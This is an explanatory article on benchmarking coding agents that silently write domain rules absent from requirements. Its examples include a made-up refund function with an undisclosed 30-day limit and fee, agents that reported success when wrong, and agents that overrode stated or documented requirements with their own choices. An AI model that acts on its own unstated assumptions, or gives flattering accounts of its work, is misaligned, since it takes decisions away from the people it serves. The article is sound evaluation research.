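# Benchmarking whether coding agents invent domain rules absent from requirements

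## Coding agents, requirements and invented domain rules

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop to carry out a request. People seldom specify everything the software they request should do. A shop owner who asks for a refund feature may not say how long customers have to claim a refund, and the agent may add a 30-day limit. The program then enforces a domain rule (a rule about the business or field the software serves, rather than how the code is written) that nobody at the business chose. Most benchmarks for coding agents measure whether the code works. To measure whether an agent invents rules, a benchmark needs tasks with a rule deliberately left out, and grading that checks more than whether the code works.

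### What a coding agent does

The model itself only takes in and produces text. The software developer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the software around the model, called the harness, gives it a list of tools, such as one that runs terminal commands. When the model's output contains a tool call, the harness runs it and puts the result into the next prompt. Anthropic's guide to its own coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, divides this cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. Claude Code also has a tool for asking the user a question, so the agent can ask about a refund period instead of guessing.

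Results depend on the harness as well as the model. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT models scored higher in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, a bare command-line harness. The gap ran from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. Those scores measure working code, but the harness probably matters at least as much for invented rules, since an agent can't ask the user about a requirement if the harness gives it no way to do so.

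### Requirements and gaps

In requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that establishes what a system should do, the word "requirement" has several senses. Glinz (2025), in *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology*, lists a need that a stakeholder perceives, a capability or property that a system must have, and a documented representation of either. A need may go undocumented, as when the shop owner holds a firm view on late refunds but leaves it out of the request. Or the owner may never have thought about late refunds, in which case there is no hidden requirement to discover and somebody has to decide what the rule should be. Glinz defines a complete requirements document as one that contains all *known* relevant requirements, so a document can be complete and still leave that decision open.

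Here, a gap is a domain decision that the software must embody but that the request and the supplied materials do not settle. Not everything left unstated is a gap that needs the user's attention, because requirements can be implied. One of the definitions of "requirement" that NIST, the US standards agency, collects from its publications covers needs that are "stated, generally implied or obligatory". For example, a shop should not refund the same payment twice, and an agent that adds this check without being told to has not invented a rule.

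Human programmers also find gaps in requirements, but they tend to ask about them. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) use the example of a request for a "fast" query. They expect that a colleague would probably ask how fast, while an agent may make its own assumption and return code that looks like an answer. They add that once the code exists, it is hard to tell whose assumptions it contains. One of the 15 practitioners they interviewed described the agent as "making a decision even if I don't". The study graded written specifications from 114 open-source projects and did not count the agents' assumptions, so it documents the complaint but does not measure how common the behaviour is.

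### How hidden tests grade a patch

The standard way to grade coding agents comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which drew its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. The researchers selected merged changes that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests, then ran those tests before and after each change. They kept only tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294.

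The model under test receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, and it returns a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The graders apply the patch and run hidden tests, which the agent never sees. The fail-to-pass tests check whether the issue is gone, and a median of 51 other tests per task check that older functions still work. The task counts as resolved if every test passes.

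Progress on this measure has been very fast. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. By July 2026 the leaderboard tracker Steel listed Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, which *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes as a 500-task subset that people curated for clearer problem statements and reliable tests. The figures are not strictly comparable because the task sets differ, but performance has clearly improved.

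Jimenez and colleagues consider it an advantage that a model may solve an issue differently from the original programmer. Any behaviour that the tests don't exercise is left to the model. That freedom is mostly harmless in the internals of a plotting library, but more harmful when the untested behaviour determines who gets money back.

### The refund example

Suppose a shop gives an agent this request: "customers can cancel an order and get a refund". The database has an order table with the order date, a status and a shipping date that stays empty until the parcel leaves, and a payment table with the amount paid and the amount refunded. There is no policy document. The agent reads the schema and delivers this function:

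```python
def cancel_order(order, now):
    if order.status == "cancelled":
        raise CancelError("order already cancelled")
    if now - order.placed_at > timedelta(days=30):
        raise CancelError("refund period has expired")
    refund = order.payment.amount
    if order.shipped_at is not None:
        refund = refund * Decimal("0.90")
    order.payment.refund(refund)
    order.status = "cancelled"
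```

The function contains a 30-day limit and a 10% fee after shipping. Neither rule comes from the request or the schema, although the schema makes both easy to write because it includes a date and a shipping field. The agent's closing message, "Order cancellation with refunds now works", mentions neither rule.

A sensible hidden test suite for this request would cover the ordinary case, the repeated cancellation and the shop's existing functions. For an order of $80, the results look like this:

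| Case | In the hidden tests? | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Not shipped, cancelled after 2 days | Yes | Refunds $80 |
| Same order cancelled again | Yes | Raises an error, pays nothing |
| Existing checks on ordering and payment | Yes | Behaves as before |
| Shipped, cancelled after 5 days | No | Refunds $72 |
| Not shipped, cancelled after 31 days | No | Refuses |

Every test passes, so a benchmark like SWE-bench would record a success. Adding tests would not easily fix this, because a test for the shipped order needs an expected amount and the request doesn't give one. If the test's author uses the amount from the shop's real policy, the test is faulty because it fails agents for not knowing a number they were never given.

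The example is made up, but *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis* (Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar case. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer funds on a blockchain and that nobody can patch after deployment. Goel and colleagues had one language model describe existing contracts in plain English, had another write new contracts from the descriptions, and replayed the same transactions on the old and new versions. One description listed the operations of a liquidity-management contract but not who could use them. The new contract let only an owner pause and resume it and made withdrawals depend on a currency balance. It matched the original on 25% of transactions. A language model that could read the original contract then played the client and explained that any account may perform any operation and that the contract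 does no token accounting. Adding this one answer to the prompt raised the match to 100%.

That is a single contract, chosen as an illustration, and many engineers would call owner-only pausing prudent. But the pattern seems to be wider. Across 92 contracts, the question about roles raised the match by 5.8 points when asked alone, more than any other question on a ten-item checklist. Goel and colleagues attribute this partly to generators that add owner-only restrictions by convention. Some of the gain came from answers that corrected false statements in the descriptions. An audit found such statements in 76 of 100 descriptions, most often about access.

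### A case study in business software

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) studied how coding agents handle business logic when running a business process rather than writing a program. They set up a fictional company in Odoo 19, an open-core enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which firms use to keep sales, stock, purchasing, manufacturing and staff records. They gave the company products, vendors, price lists, bills of material and lead times. The agent's only tool was a bash command line, which it used to write and run scripts against the live system. It also got database credentials and basic examples of five Odoo data models, but no full documentation.

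Each task combined an instruction with a policy. In one task, a customer needed 40 ergonomic chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another needed 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The company had to keep a gross margin of at least 25% and minimize procurement costs. After each task, a verifier checked the database against a rubric covering constraints, cost, links between records and adherence to policy.

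The agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80% on an initial set of 10 easy scenarios. Ivanov and colleagues then ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 20 scenarios of rising difficulty, and performance broke down as the number of constraints grew. GPT-5's business plans were at least as good as Claude's, but it made more mistakes in its calls to Odoo and scored lower overall.

The failure closest to an invented rule came from a task to scrap faulty LED boards with condensation damage. The agent asserted that boards with water damage must be stored in a fridge, but they were in the warehouse with all the other boards. Querying a "fridge" location was reasonable given that belief, but no such location existed. The query returned no results, and the agent assumed that the boards had already been discarded.

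Unlike the refund example, this task had no gap. The location of the boards was in the database, so a better search would have corrected the agent, whereas no search of the shop's schema would reveal a refund period. In both cases, the agent turned an unsupported belief about the business into working code.

In another task, the policy allowed orders only from American vendors. The agent understood this rule but enforced a different one by filtering for vendors whose names contained words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst", even though Odoo stores a country for each vendor.

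### Why these errors stay silent

The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to a difference in feedback. A bad import, a malformed payload or a wrong field name raises an exception, and the agent reads the error and tries again. Most business mistakes raise no such error. Odoo rejects plainly invalid entries, but it does not flag a poor choice or a broken policy. The fridge query, for example, raised no error because an empty result is valid.

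The refund function behaves the same way. A misspelt column name would stop it at once, but it runs without error whether the refund is $72 or $80. The agent's own verification step may not catch the problem either. If the agent writes a test for the 30-day limit, the test passes because it is based on the same assumption as the code.

Ivanov and colleagues also suggest that training causes the problem, because models get dense feedback on whether code runs and so learn to treat a clean run as a finished task. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Other work supports their narrower claim that ordinary checks miss business errors. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company against business rules. In about 60% of the runs with a violation, the violation left no visible trace in the final state of the data.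 This figure does not carry over to refund functions, because the agents broke rules rather than inventing them and delivered no code.

The case study covers only twenty scenarios and two models from 2025, which is enough to show that a failure happens, but Ivanov and colleagues give no rate for unsupported beliefs like the one about the fridge. Two of that group, Rana and Ivanov (2026), later built 300 Odoo tasks for *Anchor* and tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents met every hard constraint in 25.9% of trials. That average combines coding agents with weaker ones that click through the screen, and Claude Opus 4.7 as a coding agent solved 60.7% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. Business rules remained hard for these models, but the task instructions give agents the constraints and objectives needed for a fair grade, so the results measure how often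 agents break known rules, not how often they make up missing ones.

### What a benchmark of invented rules would count

The benchmark mainly counts invented rules, which are domain rules that the delivered code enforces without support in the request, the materials or settled convention, and that the agent does not disclose to the user. If the agent's closing message had included "I assumed a 30-day limit and a 10% fee after shipping; please confirm", the rules in the same code would be declared assumptions, and the shop owner could quickly remove them. A gap in the requirements counts as a flagged gap if the agent either declares its assumptions or asks the user about the gap before coding.

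An agent could avoid inventing rules by asking about everything, so the benchmark must also count needless flags, which are questions or declared assumptions about things the task already specifies. A natural control is the same task with the missing rule restored, called the complete twin. If the request states that refunds are available for 14 days with no fee, an agent that still asks about the refund period is not reading carefully.

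Semantic fidelity is the broader measure of the code itself, defined as how closely its domain rules match those the requirements support. Let $R$ be the set of supported rules, including those that settled convention supplies, and $C$ the set that the code enforces. Then $R \setminus C$ contains the dropped rules, $C \setminus R$ contains the added ones, and fidelity is perfect when both are empty. The refund function drops no rules and adds two. The 30-day limit could also be counted as damaging the stated right to cancel, so a scorer has to decide in advance not to count it twice. Declaring the two added rules would not change $C$, so semantic fidelity and the count of invented rules need separate scores.

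Dropped rules are also a problem. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moved an old system to new code and kept the explicit validations, but lost rules that the old code expressed indirectly. One lost rule blocked the deletion of certain consumption codes, depending on a value the program loaded from its database at startup.

Other researchers use "fidelity" for related measures that would not catch the refund rules. Goel and colleagues score agreement with an existing program, which assumes that somebody has already made the missing decision. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026) generate questions and answers from code, then have a model answer the same questions from a written specification alone. The score is the share of answers that match. They aim to recover specifications from old systems, so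 they treat the code as the authority. In the shop example, their procedure would treat the refund period missing from the specification as an omission and propose adding the agent's 30-day limit to the requirements.

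## Telling an invented rule from a reasonable inference

A program has to do something even in cases its specification never mentions. When a customer cancels on day 31, the shop's code either issues a refund or refuses one. A benchmark therefore can't count every unstated behaviour as an invention, and it needs a test for which ones have enough support. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software from incomplete client requirements, uses a prompt that allows reasonable choices about unspecified details but says agents must "not invent additional mandatory rules". The agent is left to tell the two apart, and a grader needs a more exact test.

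### Rules and the premises behind them

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out a useful account of this in the 1990s. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, separate the requirement, which is what the customer wants to be true in the world, from the specification, which is what the machine does at its boundary with the world. A specification meets a requirement only given certain facts about the surroundings, which hold whatever the machine does. *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) gives their formula for this "satisfaction argument":

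$$S, K \vdash R$$

Here $S$ is the specification, $K$ is domain knowledge, $R$ is the requirement, and $\vdash$ means that $R$ follows from $S$ and $K$ together.

Their worked example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer wants nobody to enter without paying and anyone who has paid to be able to enter. The software can detect coins and pushes on the barrier but not entries, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. Since it can't make anybody insert a coin, it has to prevent unpaid entries. The derivation needs two facts about the turnstile: pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. The first means that entries never exceed pushes, so the software only has to keep pushes from exceeding coins. Whenever the two counts are equal, it must lock the barrier before the next push, which the turnstile's hydraulic damping delays by at least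 760 milliseconds.

A developer could easily have added a rule here that payments and entries must alternate, since many turnstiles take one coin and then admit one person. This customer doesn't want that rule because it would inconvenience teachers who bring groups of children. The developer couldn't have learned this preference from the mechanics of the turnstile, and Jackson and Zave say that determining the requirements is the customer's prerogative.

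The same analysis works for the refund function. Code that refuses a refund on day 31 satisfies the shop's request only if the shop's customers have no claim to a refund after 30 days, and the agent supplied that premise itself. Graders can check each rule in the code this way, by writing down the premises that would justify it and looking for a source for each premise.

By Zave's own account, the framework matured in a 1997 paper, *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list of definitions from that paper, classes domain knowledge as indicative, meaning that it describes the world as it is without or in spite of the machine. Requirements are optative, meaning that they describe the world as people would like it to be because of the machine. The 30-day premise, "Refunds end after 30 days", looks like an indicative statement about the shop.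 But if the owner has never set a period, it describes nothing, and the agent has made the owner's decision while appearing to report a fact.

Engineers more often worry about premises that are false. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* discusses a serious incident involving an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in the rain. The braking logic may have relied on the premise that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway, which is false when the plane aquaplanes. Physical analysis or a landing on a wet runway can expose that mistake, but no experiment on the shop's software can show that 30 days is wrong, because only the owner can say whether it is.

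### Four classes of support

Domain rules in delivered code fall into four classes, based on what supports them. A rule is *stated* if the request contains it. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, applies this strictly, calling a requirement explicit only if the auditing agent can quote a clause of the task that states it. A rule is *recoverable* if the request omits it but the supplied code, schema, records or documents determine it. It is *settled by convention* if the project doesn't specify it but law, professional practice or the ordinary meaning of the words leaves no real choice. Any other rule is *open*, and all invented rules are in this class.

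The refund example supplies cases of each:

| What the code does | Class | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a refund when a customer cancels | Stated | The request says so |
| Treats an order with a shipping date as shipped | Recoverable | In the schema, the date stays empty until the parcel leaves |
| Never refunds more than the customer paid | Settled by convention | Anything above the price is compensation or a gift |
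| Rounds refunds to whole cents | Settled by convention | A card refund can't include a fraction of a cent |
| Honours a legal cooling-off period | Settled by convention if the materials show where the shop sells, otherwise open | The law binds the shop whatever the owner prefers |
| Applies a limit found only in an old comment | Recoverable if current code or data confirm it, otherwise open | The comment may record a policy the shop has dropped |
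| Refuses after 30 days | Open | Shops differ, and some set no limit |
| Keeps 10% after shipping | Open | Shops differ on whether to charge and how much |

Convention only partly settles how to round. A 10% fee on a $79.99 order leaves $71.991, which by convention must be rounded to a whole number of cents, but the convention doesn't specify whether to round up or down. The difference is trivial for a single order, so a benchmark can reasonably treat the direction as a coding choice.

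The cooling-off period is a harder case. EU law generally gives people who buy goods online 14 days from delivery to withdraw. That is a minimum, so the shop can't refuse a withdrawal within those 14 days, but the law leaves open whether it should accept a cancellation on day 60. The agent's rule can also conflict with the law. The refund function counts 30 days from the order date, so if a parcel arrives on day 25, the function refuses refunds after day 30 even though the buyer can withdraw until day 39.

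A payment module might contain the comment "no refunds after 14 days" even though nothing in the shop's software calls the module any more. The comment is evidence about the shop, but an agent that silently enforces 14 days is guessing that the policy still holds. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a useful standard for such cases. Its tasks centre on discoverable requirements, and human reviewers check that the evidence in the workspace "pins down a unique required behaviour". An uncorroborated comment doesn't meet that standard, so the agent's best option is to show it to the owner.

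A rule can be recoverable and still easy to miss. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, the agent lost thresholds buried in database query filters and an optional parameter that removes the energy type from a list. The old code contained both, so a better reading would have found them. What counts as recoverable also depends on what the agent can open. An agent that has only the source files can't recover a rule that takes its values from a database. Labelers therefore have to judge each case against the specific materials the agent is given.

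Part of this labelling can be automated. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) gives a language model a requirement, an ambiguous term, a clarifying question and passages retrieved from the project's documents, and asks for a yes or no on whether any passage answers the question. For the shop, the question might be "How long after ordering can a customer cancel?" A person can easily check a "yes", but a "no" is weaker evidence because retrieval may have missed the right passage.

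### The competent-developers test

The boundary between convention and open questions is the hardest to draw. One workable test is whether competent developers with the same materials would all adopt the rule. A benchmark author gives the request and schema to several developers who don't confer, then asks each what should happen to particular orders. The developers have to be allowed to answer "I would ask the client." They should all agree about refunds above the amount paid. The author should expect varied answers about the day-31 cancellation, or many developers saying they would ask. The developers also have to know the client's field, since a panel of game developers may well disagree about an accounting rule that every bookkeeper knows.

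Language models would be a cheaper panel, and *TestJack* uses them as one. It counts an unstated requirement as inferable if most models implement it without being told. This makes sense there because the method considers only behaviour that the benchmark's reference solution already implements, so the majority is agreeing with an independent answer. When a refund period is deliberately left out of the requirements, there is no reference answer. If most models write 30 days, a majority vote would accept as a reasonable inference the kind of invented rule that the benchmark is meant to catch.

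Agreement between repeated runs of one model has the same weakness. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model translated each of 64 hemodialysis requirements into logic five times, and a solver compared the translations and flagged 12 requirements as sensitive to interpretation. After an automatic clarification step, all 12 had a single reading. Such disagreement is a good sign that a text needs attention, but the final agreement doesn't establish that a clinician would choose the same reading.

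Human panels can also agree on the wrong thing. Developers who have built several shops have probably seen many 30-day limits, and they might all write one. The zoo's turnstile and the owner-only pausing in the previous section's smart contract could mislead a panel in the same way. The test therefore needs a second question, preferably put to people who run such businesses, about whether a sensible client could want something else. If so, the requirements leave the rule undecided, however many developers agree on it.

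The opposite error is to demand too much agreement. In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) asked 104 practitioners about 12 conditional clauses and found that their interpretations differed. Suppose the shop's request had said, "If the order has not shipped, the customer gets a full refund." Some readers will conclude that shipped orders get less, and others that the sentence doesn't cover them. If the test requires unanimity, even rules that the client believes they stated may be classed as open. A benchmark probably needs a threshold somewhat below unanimity, and it should drop borderline cases rather than force a label on them.

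### Dropped, approximated and satisficed rules

A domain rule in the code can be wrong without being invented. Suppose the refund policy in the request allows customers to cancel within 14 days of delivery for a full refund, but the schema has a shipping date and no delivery date. An agent that writes no time check has dropped a stated rule. An agent that counts 14 days from the shipping date has approximated the rule badly. An agent that refuses to refund sale items has invented a rule, because nothing in the request or schema treats sale items differently.

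Ivanov and colleagues make similar distinctions in their Odoo study. They use "ignored constraints" for rules that drop out before the agent starts reasoning, and "lazy heuristics" for a correct understanding with an incorrect implementation, such as the filter that looked for American-sounding vendor names. Their "hallucinations", where correct code is based on a wrong understanding of the world, come closest to invention. A grader can show that code drops or approximates a rule by pointing to the sentence the code violates, but to show that the sale-item rule is invented, the grader has to establish that nothing in the materials supports it.

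Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe another error, which can look like an approximation in the finished code. They take the word "satisficing" from Herbert Simon, who used it for settling on an option that is good enough. An agent satisfices on a stated requirement when three conditions hold:

1. It considers an implementation choice that meets the requirement as the task describes it.
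2. It commits to another choice it has considered, which does not meet the requirement.
3. It accepts that choice, because the choice does meet the requirement under the agent's own premises.

The definition builds on the satisfaction argument. The agent's "reason" is the set of premises that don't follow from the task description. In the shop example, an agent might consider adding a delivery date but use the shipping date instead. Its "reason" would be that parcels usually arrive quickly.

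Wang and Zhang's example comes from cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. The task required a method that repairs failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields". The agent, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which would have complied. But it also aimed to keep the original error for any field the new data didn't cover, a preference absent from the task. It switched to merging everything, which let new data overwrite good fields, and described this as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests. The agent put an unrequested preference ahead of a stated requirement, so satisficing and invention can overlap.

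Wang and Zhang expose such choices by interrupting the agent just before it writes code. In a message purportedly from the task's maintainers, they ask where the agent concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. They disclose in the next message that the maintainers did not write the first one, and the agent then checks each reported choice against the task. On the 113 tasks of the DeepSWE benchmark, GPT-5.6-Luna reported 90 cases of satisficing in 61 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reported 227 in 105 tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna's most common reason was that the requirement could be read another way, while DeepSeek's was that some of the situations the requirement covers would never arise.

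The procedure raised GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate on DeepSWE from 44.25% to 50.22%. The average gain was 5.09 points across three models on DeepSWE and 7.06 points across five models on a hard subset of SWE-bench Pro. Most of the benefit seems to come from the maintainers' framing. When Wang and Zhang asked the same question directly, the pass rate was 43.4%, the same as the unmodified agent's, compared with 49.6% for the full procedure. That comparison uses single runs, and the difference is about seven tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

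The counts of satisficing also need caution. They come from what agents reported before coding, including cases where the agent was still undecided, so they don't show how often finished code violates a requirement. Two language models labelled the reports, and a human checked only the labels they disagreed on. The counts are also weak evidence about invented rules, because agents were asked about requirements that the task states. An agent that adds a refund limit where the task has none could truthfully answer that it didn't depart from any requirement.

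### The objection from useful initiative

Good engineers supply obvious details without being asked, and a benchmark that discourages this would reward the wrong behaviour. In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, Gabor describes asking GPT-5 mini to write a minimal clone of git, the version-control program. The result passed simple tests but let users commit and modify files outside the repository, a serious flaw that the instructions had not mentioned. A hidden test for this flaw would penalize the agent for missing an unstated requirement, but stating the requirement would turn the task into a test of following instructions. Gabor would rather leave out requirements a human developer would find obvious and see which assumptions agents fail to make. GPT-5.2-codex, a stronger model, still left the flaw in 75% of a small number of runs.

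Engineers do ask agents to infer what a request leaves out. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) analyses the rules that software engineers at one company wrote for their agents. One behaviour it identifies is proactively filling in missing information using the code and the request. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) evaluates agents on requirements that users expect but never state. In one example, a user says "Turn on Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment and may need an exception for emergency contacts.

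Liu and colleagues go further and argue that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of the outcome the user needs. In their running example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so a plain retry charges customers twice. They found that 56% of the opening instructions in 100 real sessions between users and agents omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

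They then built 64 tasks with five requirements each, in two versions, one with the full specification and one with an instruction from a user who understands only part of the problem. The success rates of eight frontier models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower on the partial version. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. Prompting the models to treat the instruction as evidence raised the share of requirements met on the first submission by 16 to 34 points compared with executing it literally.

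This is strong evidence that agents infer too little, but it applies only to discoverable requirements, because these tasks leave out no other kind. In the real sessions, the agent could not have determined the other 48% of the useful later requirements from the project. Convention might have supplied some of them, but for the rest the agent could only ask or guess.

Agents should infer unstated requirements unless reasonable clients would differ on them. No sensible client wants a version-control tool that modifies files outside its repository, or a checkout that charges twice, so an agent should prevent both without being asked. A refund period is an open decision, because one shop may want 14 days, another 60 and another no limit. Gabor's advice to leave obvious details out is therefore compatible with a benchmark for invented rules, as long as the benchmark expects agents to supply those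 details and flag open decisions.

Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that agents can go wrong by taking initiative even when the answer is available. They audited 100 failed attempts at the partial tasks, and in 25 of them the main failure was that the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own, then defended its version across later submissions. The sample contains only failures and includes small models, so 25% is not an estimate of how often agents invent rules in general.

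A good engineer is often right to pick a sensible refund period and keep working, since stopping for every open question slows the work. An agent can do the same if it declares the assumption. The dispute is over whether it may stay silent. Silence is easier to defend when a wrong default does little harm and the client will soon notice it. It is harder to defend for the refund limit, because the owner may learn of the limit only when a customer complains.

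## Building tasks with a domain rule left out

Real requests rarely include a record of what their writers forgot, so a benchmark builder usually starts with a complete task and removes a rule. The difficult part is making sure the rule is completely gone, the rest of the task is intact, and the grading doesn't depend on the deleted rule.

### The refund task, step by step

The builder first needs source material with many domain rules, such as a shop, a payroll system or a clinic's booking software, rather than a plotting library, which has few. Suppose the builder picks a small web shop and starts from the request "Customers can cancel an order within 45 days of placing it and get a full refund, even if it has shipped." The repository contains the order and payment tables, a help page and some existing tests.

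Next, the builder lists the domain rules that the finished software has to enforce and every place where each one appears:

| Domain rule | Where it appears | Remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who cancels gets a refund | Request | No, since nothing would be left to build |
| Cancellation ends 45 days after the order | Request, help page, a constant in the settings, one test | Yes |
| Shipped orders also get a full refund | Request | Yes, but in a separate task |
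| A shipping date means the order has shipped | Schema | No, because the agent could recover the rule |
| A refund never exceeds the payment | Nowhere | No, because convention settles it |

The builder then deletes the 45-day rule, which leaves "Customers can cancel an order and get a full refund, even if it has shipped." The earlier refund example left both the period and the fee open, but removing one rule at a time makes it easier to tell which omission caused a given behaviour. The shortened request should still read like something a shop owner would send. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) forbids placeholders such as "TODO", which would reveal the gap.

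Deleting the sentence that states the rule is not enough, because an agent can still find the rule elsewhere. The settings file may contain `CANCEL_DAYS = 45`, a test may be named `test_cancel_on_day_46_fails`, and an email template may tell customers their last day to cancel. A careful agent could also work out the limit from sample data if the order table holds thousands of cancellations and none comes after day 45. The commit history still contains the original text, so Trinh and colleagues squash it into a single commit.

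For agents that work through tools, *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also calls for comparing the full and reduced versions across the request and the tools' names, descriptions, schemas, return values and error messages, since any of these could restore the missing information. It stores a record of every change outside the agent's workspace. For the shop, a text search for "45" and "cancel" would catch most leftovers. The builder should also give a person or a strong model the whole repository and ask them to find the cancellation period and cite the evidence. Careless removal can leave a new clue, such as an empty `CANCEL_DAYS` setting that reveals that a limit exists.

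The complete twin should differ from the gap version only in the missing rule. The simplest way is to use the cleaned repository for both and restore the 45-day rule only in the twin's request. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of specifications for research ideas, uses similar pairs. Its reviewers check that the complete version resolves the missing decision, adds no unsupported assumptions and keeps all other content. The missing decisions come from people who reproduced the research, maintainers' replies on GitHub, or the original text before the benchmark's builders removed something.

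Checking every pair takes time, so larger datasets often rely on samples. For *Asking What Matters* (2026), GPT-5 rewrote each of 500 SWE-bench Verified issues three times, leaving out randomly chosen categories of information. The researchers checked 50 of the 1,500 rewrites by hand to see whether the intended information was gone, the rest was intact and the text still looked like a plausible issue. Such a sample can show that the method mostly works, but it doesn't identify any faulty tasks among the other 1,450.

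If the twin's limit were 30 days, an agent that ignored the request and wrote its usual limit would appear to have read the rule. A less common limit, such as 45 days, makes it easier to tell whether the agent read the rule.

Finally, the builder checks both versions. The twin's hidden tests should include cancellations on days 44 and 46, and capable agents should pass them. The gap version's tests should include neither. To confirm this, the builder can run three solutions against the gap version's tests, one with no limit, one with a 30-day limit and one with a 60-day limit. If any of them fails because of its choice of limit, the tests still contain the deleted rule. The panel of developers from the previous section should also disagree about the period or say they would ask.

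When the requirements omit the refund period, an agent can avoid inventing a rule by writing no time check. Other gaps leave no neutral option. Suppose a customer buys three items for the price of two and then cancels one. The code has to refund some amount, and any amount reflects a policy. An agent that doesn't mention the gap will always invent a rule in this task, but not necessarily in the refund-period task, so a benchmark should probably report the two kinds of task separately.

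### Removing information by rule

Builders who need thousands of tasks can automate the removal. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, took 750 short programming problems, 150 from HumanEval and 600 from LiveCodeBench, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in three ways, for 2,250 variants. The same three rules would change the shop's request as follows:

| Removal rule | ClarEval's example | The shop's request |
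|---|---|---|
| Omission of the goal | "Sum the even numbers" becomes "process the numbers" | "Here is our order table. We need something for cancellations." |
| Constraint removal | "Find the shortest palindrome" becomes "find a palindrome" | "Customers can cancel an order and get a full refund, even if it has shipped." |
| Vague replacement | "Sort by id" becomes "organize by id" | "Customers can cancel within a reasonable time and get a full refund, even if it has shipped." |

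Constraint removal is the closest test for invented rules. If the goal is removed instead, the agent has to guess the whole feature, and it is hard to tell which of its rules are additions. Vague replacement is a useful companion, because the agent can see from "a reasonable time" that a limit exists but not what it is. If agents flag the vague wording but silently add a limit when the constraint is removed, they probably fail to notice the gap. If they silently pick a number in both cases, they are guessing even when the request points to the missing decision.

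Three senior engineers checked whether each rewritten task was impossible to solve without assumptions, whether it resembled a natural request, and whether the scripted answers matched the original problem. About 12% of the rewrites were discarded or rewritten again. In a blind comparison, two experts rated 50 of the rewrites 4.12 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.25 for real Stack Overflow questions.

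GPT-4o solved 89.02% of the clarified problems but only 8.94% of the ambiguous ones, ranging from 6.71% for vague terms to 10.37% for removed constraints. These figures show that the missing information was necessary to pass, but not how often the model invented something, because the tests still expected the deleted details and any other choice would fail. Li and colleagues list "hallucinated constraints" as a failure type but don't count them separately. Their example is an agent that writes "I will assume the data is sorted", which is a declared assumption under the definitions used here.

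### Mining gaps from real issues

Deliberate removal can produce gaps that no real client would leave. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the original text of GitHub issues and reconstructing what the issues left out. It began with more than 2,000 pairs of an issue and the merged change that resolved it. Successive checks for relevant tasks, working environments, stable tests and valid reference answers reduced these to 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java repositories. Of the 163 tasks, 113 are bug fixes and 50 are new features.

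Zhou and colleagues interviewed ten engineers from large technology companies to decide what counts as a missing requirement. They asked what the engineers need to know before they start coding and which omissions most often lead to wrong code. The interviews produced six categories and 57 example questions with answers. Agents running GPT-5.4 then read each issue, the repository and the merged change, and wrote questions and answers about what the issue left implicit. Another agent checked the answers against the evidence, and two of the researchers reviewed every answer.

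One task comes from OpenRefine, a tool for cleaning data. The issue describes a bug where importing tab-separated files strips spaces from the ends of fields even when the user has turned trimming off. It doesn't specify whether the fix should also change how other formats are imported. The reference answer, which matches the merged change, is that comma-separated files must be imported as before.

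The tasks contain an average of 4.53 such implicit points:

| Category | Average points per task |
|---|---|
| Functional intent | 1.21 |
| Interfaces and protocols | 0.99 |
| Technical context | 0.72 |
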